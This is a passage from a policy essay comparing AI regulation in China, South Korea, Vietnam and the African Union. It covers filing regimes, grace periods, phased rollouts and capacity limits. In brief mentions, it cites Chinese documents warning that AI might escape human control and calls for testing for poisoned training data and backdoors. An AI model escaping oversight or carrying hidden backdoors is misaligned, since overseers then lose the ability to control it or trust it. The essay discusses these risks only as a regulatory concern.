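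The wording also leaves out a service offered only abroad. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify, since the Measures regulate services and do not mention weights. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A developer that also runs a public chatbot on the model must file the chatbot, but weights that others have downloaded still cannot be recalled.

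Even for public services, regulators rely heavily on enforcement after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the July digest of the law firm 植德律师事务所. The number of non-compliant products is more than six times the number of services and applications on the register. It shows how much the regulator finds only once products are in use, but it does not measure how many companies evade the check, because some of the products may never have needed a filing.

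### Severe risks in the newer documents

Chinese officials have paid more attention to severe risks since 2025, mostly in nonbinding documents. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC's guidance and has published a safety framework every year since 2024. The preface to its September *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human control. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

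Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television report, says regulators can measure companies against it, and expects firms to comply partly to win users' trust. The framework could also lead to a stricter standard. The current standard on content grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from February 2024, and took effect twenty months later. If the framework's sections on agents took as long to become a standard, it would take effect in the spring of 2028.

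The tests themselves have changed less. In July 2026 the government began building a safety benchmark for large models, but its targets are data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). In September Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The 2025 standard already tells companies to inspect their models for backdoors, but Wang's remark suggests that few outsiders check whether they do it well. The standard's American translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter demands while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

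The most concrete recent change is a set of interim measures for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. The CAC and four other departments issued them in April 2026, and they took effect in July. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the measures require companies to plan for security from deployment until the service closes, and forbid them to pass users' conversations to third parties. They protect people who confide in a chatbot, but do not address catastrophic risks.

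### Why China has passed narrow rules first

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) places the companion rules in a series that began in March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and synthetic voices, followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures in August 2023. Each set covers one technology, and ministries can amend such rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

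China has moved slowly toward a general AI law. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, but the standing committee of the national legislature planned to debate a bill only when circumstances allowed. The government's planning commission repeated the promise in July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and again on 3 November, when China still had no unified AI law, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

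Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends this order in an interview with the legal newspaper 法治日报, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi would regulate urgent matters first and legislate on each matter once there is enough experience with it. AI differs so much between industries that a narrow rule can be precise where a general law would offer only vague principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local laws provide experience for a national law. Zhi would delay the general law until legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work.

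Dai Xin of Peking University adds in the same interview that regulators could act quickly on AI because they reused methods from social media, online games and e-commerce. This reuse probably also explains what the tests look for. The agency had long experience finding forbidden posts, so it already knew how to build keyword lists and question banks, but it had no comparable experience with AI agents.

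The government justifies its regulatory restraint as a way to support development. The Interim Measures call for "tolerant and cautious" management, and the 2026 framework describes promoting innovation as the first priority, though it also ranks safety and development as equally important. Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace research institute, told CCTV News that regulatory sandboxes give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. Zhi wants the future law to give prominence to encouraging innovation.

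Much of this is close to Collingridge's advice to take small steps that are easy to correct. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, likewise describes local AI laws as trials for national safety rules. But lawmakers learn from a trial only about what it covers, and the drafts that Hangzhou and Xiamen published in July were regulations to promote the AI industry. Beijing may therefore learn more from them about subsidies and data than about dangerous models.

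Narrow rules also work best for narrow products. The same general-purpose model can write a deepfake script and attack a network, and rules for each use may leave no one responsible for regulating the model itself. Zhi's first condition for a general law is also hard to meet, since AI may change faster than legislators can understand it. Even Zhi thinks the present rules need more authority, and wants to move filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-level law at a suitable time.

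"Urgent first" does not specify who decides what is urgent. Chinese regulators first required pre-launch checks for services that can shape public opinion. They have so far offered only guidance on loss of control. A government that feared an AI takeover more than unrest would have chosen the opposite order. Defenders of China's approach can answer that in 2023 chatbots were already producing falsehoods and obscenity, whereas dangerous agents were still mostly hypothetical.

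### What growth under the filing system shows

The register grew from 302 filed services at the end of 2024 to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and companies added almost 500 more in the first ten months of 2026. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that the number of people using generative AI in China rose by 141.7% in 2025 to 602 million. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have also released models with around a trillion parameters.

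This is good evidence against the claim that any compulsory check before launch will cripple an AI industry. It also weakens the argument, common in Washington, that competition with China leaves no time for such checks, since Chinese companies already wait longer on average than the 45 days in Warner's bill. But the figures do not rule out harm to the industry, because the register allows no before-and-after comparison like Peltzman's and omits services that companies abandoned or never proposed. Chinese developers also had some protection at home, because the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

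The register is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model could pass every content test and still be very good at hacking. The best argument that the system might help is that it has given China some of what a stricter regime would need: a list of AI services and their providers, officials who can ask about training data, and companies used to testing before launch. China could add tests of dangerous abilities to the filing, but it would also have to extend the filing to cover companies' internal use of models.

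A country with strong protection of speech could not copy China's list of risks. American courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that kept a chatbot from the public because its answers harmed the national image. A legislature could more easily copy the procedure and replace the political questions with tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. These tests would probably take longer, because a clerk can recognise an obscene answer in seconds, while judging whether a model could hack a power station takes specialists.

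## South Korea, Vietnam and the African Union: phasing in rules for reasons of industry and capacity

China could require checks early partly because its internet regulator already had staff and methods for policing online content. Governments elsewhere often say that their companies or institutions are not ready for full oversight, so they phase it in. South Korea has put its AI law into force but suspended the fines. Vietnam gives older AI systems 12 or 18 months to comply. The African Union set aside two years to build institutions before starting its main projects.

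### The political argument for phases

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) argue that no government can impose comprehensive oversight at once. Their subject is the dangers that language models pose to democracy, such as propaganda tailored to individual voters. The table lists the four obstacles they see and how they expect phases to remove them.

| Obstacle | How phases should remove it |
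|---|---|
| The public cares little about large-scale risks before a crisis | Early successes that people can see build support |
| Agencies lack technical expertise | Staff learn by doing the work on a small scale |
| Companies resist rules that give them no advantage | Companies that comply early win public trust and an edge over competitors |
| Rules lack legitimacy if officials write them before hearing the people affected | Those people take part from the start and form a coalition for later rules |

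In the first two years of the plan, a government sets out people's rights, including a right to appeal automated decisions, and towns test political chatbots and content moderation under supervision. In years three and four, assessment becomes compulsory for the systems most dangerous to elections: automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters. Committees can then order changes or shut a system down. Medium-risk systems follow in years five and six, with local boards judging those that mainly affect one community. After that, the government keeps revising the rules.

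The committees would use a severity score, which in its simplest form is a weighted average of four ratings between 0 and 1: the harm to democracy, how easily someone could exploit the system, how easily the harm could spread, and how many people are exposed. A voter chatbot in one town that rates 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.675 with equal weights, but 0.33 if a group put 70% of the weight on exposure and 10% on each of the others. The score depends heavily on who chooses the weights, which is a good reason to involve the people affected before it has legal force.

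The timetable is harder to defend. If a country started in January 2027, it would not require voter chatbots to be assessed until January 2029, which in the United States would be two months after a presidential election.

Some obstacles may also grow during the phase-in. A company with millions of users has more to lose from a strict rule than one that has not launched yet, which is Collingridge's point about entrenchment. Sahoo and Chhawacharia predict that early compliance will benefit companies, but when the European Union postponed its high-risk rules, the companies that had prepared on time gained no advantage over those that had waited. But weak public concern already looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025, at least in the United States, judging by the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026.

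An advocate of oversight before deployment could accept all four obstacles and conclude that deployment should wait until the later phases are complete. The best reply is that the same obstacles also make it hard to delay deployment. A government without public support or expert staff cannot hold back a popular product for six years, so it may have to choose between phased rules and none. This reply concerns what is politically possible and doesn't show that the products are safe in the meantime.

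Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their plan is specific to Western democracies, assumes institutions are willing to share power, and has few ways to compel powerful companies. South Korea, Vietnam and the African Union have each phased in oversight for more practical reasons.

### South Korea's duties without fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI and to those that provide it in products, including foreign ones, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, lists the three areas it covers:

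- **High-impact AI**, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, for example in health care or lending. A company decides whether its system counts, or asks the government, and is expected to assess the system's effects.
- **High-performance AI**, the Korean term for the most powerful models. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, the same figure as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Developers must identify and reduce the risks.
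- **Generative AI**. Companies must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces.

Korean officials called the safety duties for frontier models a world first, although the European Union's duties for such models had begun the previous August. Neither the Korean nor the EU law requires developers to get official approval before deploying a model.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, promised a grace period of at least one year. The grace period covers investigations as well as fines, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation.

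The government is phasing in the rules mainly to help industry. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the ministry puts industrial growth ahead of punishing companies and wants to give them time to prepare. The guide says that in the EU, by contrast, tools need extensive government evaluation before launch. That exaggerates the difference, since a European company will assess its own hiring software.

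Some critics wanted the government to suspend the duties too. The ministry refused in September 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*) and again in December. By then it had consulted the public on the detailed rules, and the comments concentrated on the definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Start-ups had reason to worry about unclear definitions because they can less easily afford lawyers. When the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed about a hundred AI start-ups late that year, almost none had a working plan for complying.

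Civil society groups made the opposite complaint. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and others objected that the "users" the Act protects are mainly the hospitals, banks and public bodies that run AI systems, and that it does little for the patients and borrowers those systems assess. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* accuses the government of neutralising its own law. It quotes ministry documents stating that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the committee that oversees the law from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee.

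The ministry opened a support desk for businesses when the law took effect. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the government had not finished the preparatory work that the Act required in 2025, including lower-level rules and committees, and many practical problems remained after the law took effect. The grace period therefore gave officials as well as companies extra time. The ministry promised "at least" a year, so the period will end no earlier than 22 January 2027 and could be extended. Because fines and most investigations are suspended, the first year provides almost no evidence of how well the Act works.

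A grace period for fines protects the public only if most companies comply anyway. The ministry also suspended investigations, giving up its best means of finding out whether they do. It could have inspected a sample of companies and published the common mistakes without fining anyone. That would have helped start-ups understand the definitions and given officials practice before enforcement began. The exceptions are a poor substitute because they allow an investigation only after something has gone badly wrong.

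The fines are also too small to explain such a long delay. Park (2026) gives the maximum as 30 million won, about $20,000. A foreign company must appoint a Korean representative if, among other tests, its yearly revenue is at least a trillion won. A company with that revenue earns the maximum fine in about a quarter of an hour. The same fine could be serious for a start-up with five employees, but the government could have suspended fines only for small firms. A large company would have more reason to fear the ministry's power to order it to correct or suspend a service.

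Japan's AI law of 2025 contains no penalties, so the Japanese government had nothing to suspend.

### Vietnam's extra time for existing systems

Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026 and requires more before deployment than South Korea's does. According to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a provider must classify its system as low, medium or high risk before putting it into use, and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment. The Prime Minister lists the high-risk systems that an outside body must certify, and providers may assess the others themselves, as in the EU.

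Vietnam's phase-in applies to AI systems already in operation on 1 March 2026. Most must comply by 1 March 2027, and those in health care, education and finance by 1 September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026). Until its deadline, a system may keep running unless the authorities find that it poses a risk of serious harm. They can then have it suspended or shut down.

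Vietnam's rule for existing systems is stricter than the European exemption that let the invented hiring program Alder stay on sale unassessed. A program like Alder that was in use before Vietnam's law took effect has until March 2027 to meet the duties for its level of risk, whether or not anyone changes it. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025, so a company that wanted to delay the new checks by launching early had less than twelve weeks to do so.

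The law gives no reason for allowing health care, education and finance an extra six months. The longer period is surprising because a mistake in a hospital can kill somebody, and the law itself names health care and education as fields that need stricter risk management. One likely reason is that these sectors already depend on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, by Hạo Thiên, covers a presentation of the law by an official at the science ministry's digital technology institute and notes that AI was already in wide use in finance, health and education before the country had clear rules. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a program cannot replace it quickly, and switching it off might also harm patients. Ministries also have to write detailed rules for their own fields.

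That justifies giving hospitals longer to complete an assessment, but not to do simpler things, such as telling the ministry which systems they use or reporting serious incidents. The transition rule postpones a provider's duties as a group, so the authorities may have the power to stop a dangerous hospital system without knowing that the hospital has one. A law could require notification within a month and leave the assessment until later.

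Vietnam's broader reasons are growth, capacity and independence. *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, says the aim is to balance controlling risk with promoting innovation. SGGP's newspaper report *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law* puts more weight on catching up with other countries and relying less on foreign models. Much of the law therefore supports industry. Small companies get free self-assessment tools, vouchers for computing power and help with the cost of assessments. This eases the burden on small firms more directly than a delay does, because a company that cannot afford an assessment this year may not be able to afford one next year either.

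The government also needs time to finish the rules. More than a dozen articles leave the details to later regulations, and Baker McKenzie calls several issues vague. But unfinished rules cannot fully explain the transition periods, because Vietnam applied its law at once to new systems, whose makers face the same uncertainty. Fairness to people who relied on the old law and fear of disrupting services explain them better.

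### The African Union's two phases

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Vietnam belongs, chose a voluntary guide in 2024, partly because its members differ widely in their capacity to regulate. The African Union, which has 55 member states, faces even larger differences. In July 2024 its executive council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a plan for governments that does not bind companies.

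Phase 1 of the African Union's strategy covers 2025 and 2026. Governments should write national AI strategies, raise money and create bodies to oversee AI, while the Union trains officials, sets up an advisory board and chooses research centres to study the effects of AI. After a review in 2027, Phase 2 begins in 2028 with the core projects. The strategy's aims for 2030 include more computing power, better data, rules and technical standards for safety, and wider use of AI in farming, health and education.

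The African Union strategy's phases determine when governments will have the people and institutions to impose duties on companies, not when those duties begin, as in the other cases. Meanwhile, companies can deploy AI under existing laws on matters such as data protection and consumer rights. The strategy proposes one early check, a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to develop new large-scale systems. Requiring review before development would be unusually strict, but most of the models that Africans use come from abroad, and a foreign developer would have little reason to apply.

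By late 2026 the first phase had produced many more documents than regulators. According to the strategy, six African countries had a stand-alone AI strategy in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted 17 in April 2026, according to APC's *Is gender surviving Africa's AI policy boom?*. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* reports that about 15 countries have formal frameworks and another 24 are drafting one. In its index, compiled by 97 researchers across 54 countries, every region of the continent scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. Few countries had set aside a budget for AI policy or created an independent authority to oversee AI.

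The leading countries vary too. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reports that Kenya wants more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, Nigeria is planning trials in health and farming, and Rwanda proposes a Responsible AI Office to coordinate public projects. South Africa, which has some of the continent's largest data centres, still had only a general framework from 2024. Gabon was completing its strategy at the end of November, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026).

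Regional work had made similar progress. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Community's ministers had a draft strategy before them in November. An African Union advisory group on AI was active by April, when its chair briefed the Union's Peace and Security Council (2026). The first phase has delivered some of what it promised on paper, but much of the capacity for oversight will still be missing when it ends this month. The 2027 review could postpone the second phase until more of that capacity exists, but that would also delay the projects meant to bring the benefits.

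### Why African governments want time

Few countries have regulators who could check an AI system. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue that many African countries passed data protection laws but never set up the authority to enforce them, or gave it too little money. They fear the same will happen with AI laws, especially since the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills follow the EU's approach, which assumes well-funded regulators and citizens who know their rights.

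Computing power is also scarce. According to Lawyers Hub, Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity and about 3% of its AI specialists. Companies and governments therefore depend on foreign models and cloud services. This dependence weakens a regulator's position, because a foreign developer can ignore a small market more easily than it can ignore Europe. It also exposes users to decisions made abroad. When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it aimed the order at foreigners, and an African hospital that relied on the model would have had no say in the decision.

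The other reason is development. The strategy cites an estimate that generative AI could add $2.2–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that Africa would gain $110–220 billion if it captured 5% of that. The 5% is an assumption, and the strategy acknowledges that evidence of AI's economic effects in Africa is lacking. The case for particular uses is stronger, because software that diagnoses crop disease or reads medical scans could help most where experts are scarcest.

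### What a lack of capacity justifies

A shortage of regulators explains why oversight is late, but it does not make a medical AI program more accurate. It also weakens the usual case for phased oversight, which assumes that somebody will monitor early use and stop it if necessary. Van de Poel's conditions for a fair experiment on society include both monitoring and the ability to stop. A country without a working regulator may be unable to meet either condition, so limited capacity is a reason to introduce rules later but also a reason not to expand use before they arrive.

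The people with the weakest protection may also face the largest risks. A program trained mostly on foreign data is more likely to fail where its makers never tested it, and the strategy predicts that systems from other regions will suit African conditions poorly. Yilma and Mutung'u give the example of automated content moderation, which performs poorly in African languages. People harmed by such a system may have no authority to complain to and no money for a lawyer. If developers use what they learn to improve the product for richer customers, the people who bore the risk will have received little of the benefit.

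Some of the harm comes from developing AI rather than deploying it. Many Africans work for the global AI industry, labelling data or viewing violent material so that models can learn to filter it. Lawyers Hub found that none of the national strategies it assessed explicitly dealt with their working conditions. Delaying the use of AI in Africa would not help these workers, because their work mostly goes into models that companies train and sell elsewhere.

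Supporters of early use can reply that waiting hurts the same people. As with drug approval, much depends on how refusal would affect patients, and in a district with no specialist it may leave them with nobody.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a health ministry is considering software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Of 10,000 people screened, 200 have the disease, and nurses working alone find 100 of them. In the country where its makers tested it, the software would find 170. If it finds only 140 in the new country, that is still 40 more than the nurses would find alone, and delaying the software by a year would deny those 40 people early treatment. But if older X-ray machines produce blurred images, it might find only 80, and nurses who trusted it over their own judgement would miss 20 people they would otherwise have caught.

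To find out which of these it faces, the ministry has to test the software rather than reason about capacity or development. It can do this without a national AI regulator, by running the software on a few hundred old X-rays from patients who turned out to have tuberculosis. That is easily enough to distinguish a program that finds 70% of cases from one that finds 40%. The ministry should also check how many healthy people the software wrongly flags, and then start in a few clinics where nurses record their own opinion before they see the result. The reply about lost benefits is therefore a good objection to requiring a complete regulatory system first, but a weak objection to requiring a cheap test that takes a few weeks.

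This reasoning holds only if the harm is local and visible. A small trial in one district does not protect against a frontier model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and most African governments could not test a model for that risk. They have a strong interest in the developers' host countries testing for it, but very little control over whether those countries do.

### Relying on another country's approval

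A government that cannot assess an AI system itself could accept a foreign regulator's assessment. Many small countries already do this with medicines, relying on a larger country's regulator or the World Health Organization's list of approved products. Vietnam's law encourages international cooperation on recognising the results of conformity assessments. A country that accepted foreign assessments would need only enough staff to check the paperwork and test whatever differs locally, such as the language or the equipment.

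There are few foreign approvals to rely on yet. The EU's high-risk rules have not taken effect, the terms of the American review are secret, and China's filing mainly tests for forbidden content, which is of little use to a hospital in Ghana. Relying on foreign approvals may become a good option in a few years, first for products such as medical devices, where outside bodies already do some of the checking.

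A foreign approval also reflects foreign conditions, so the X-ray software might deserve its approval in the country where its makers tested it and still fail elsewhere. A country that relies on foreign approvals also has to act on their withdrawal. If the original regulator recalls a product, officials in the second country must know who is using it. The African Union's strategy recommends public registers of the AI systems in use and any incidents they cause, which would help officials trace users even before their country could assess AI systems itself.

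Neighbouring countries could also share a regulator. Lawyers Hub concludes that most African states are too small to control their own computing power, data and rules, and that regional groups are the smallest units that can. One East African office could test a product once for several countries, hire specialists whom none of them could afford alone, and offer developers a market they would be less likely to ignore. Its members would have to agree on how cautious to be, and a government eager for investment might approve a product that the office had refused.

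Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy, which requires neither a regulator nor an agreement. The African Union's strategy recommends standards for public purchases of AI. A health ministry's contracts could, for example, withhold payment for a diagnostic program until the seller had tested it on local patients, which would put the burden of proof on the seller. This would be oversight before deployment in the public services where the strategy expects AI to do the most good. It would not cover AI that people get elsewhere, such as a free chatbot that a farmer asks which pesticide to use.
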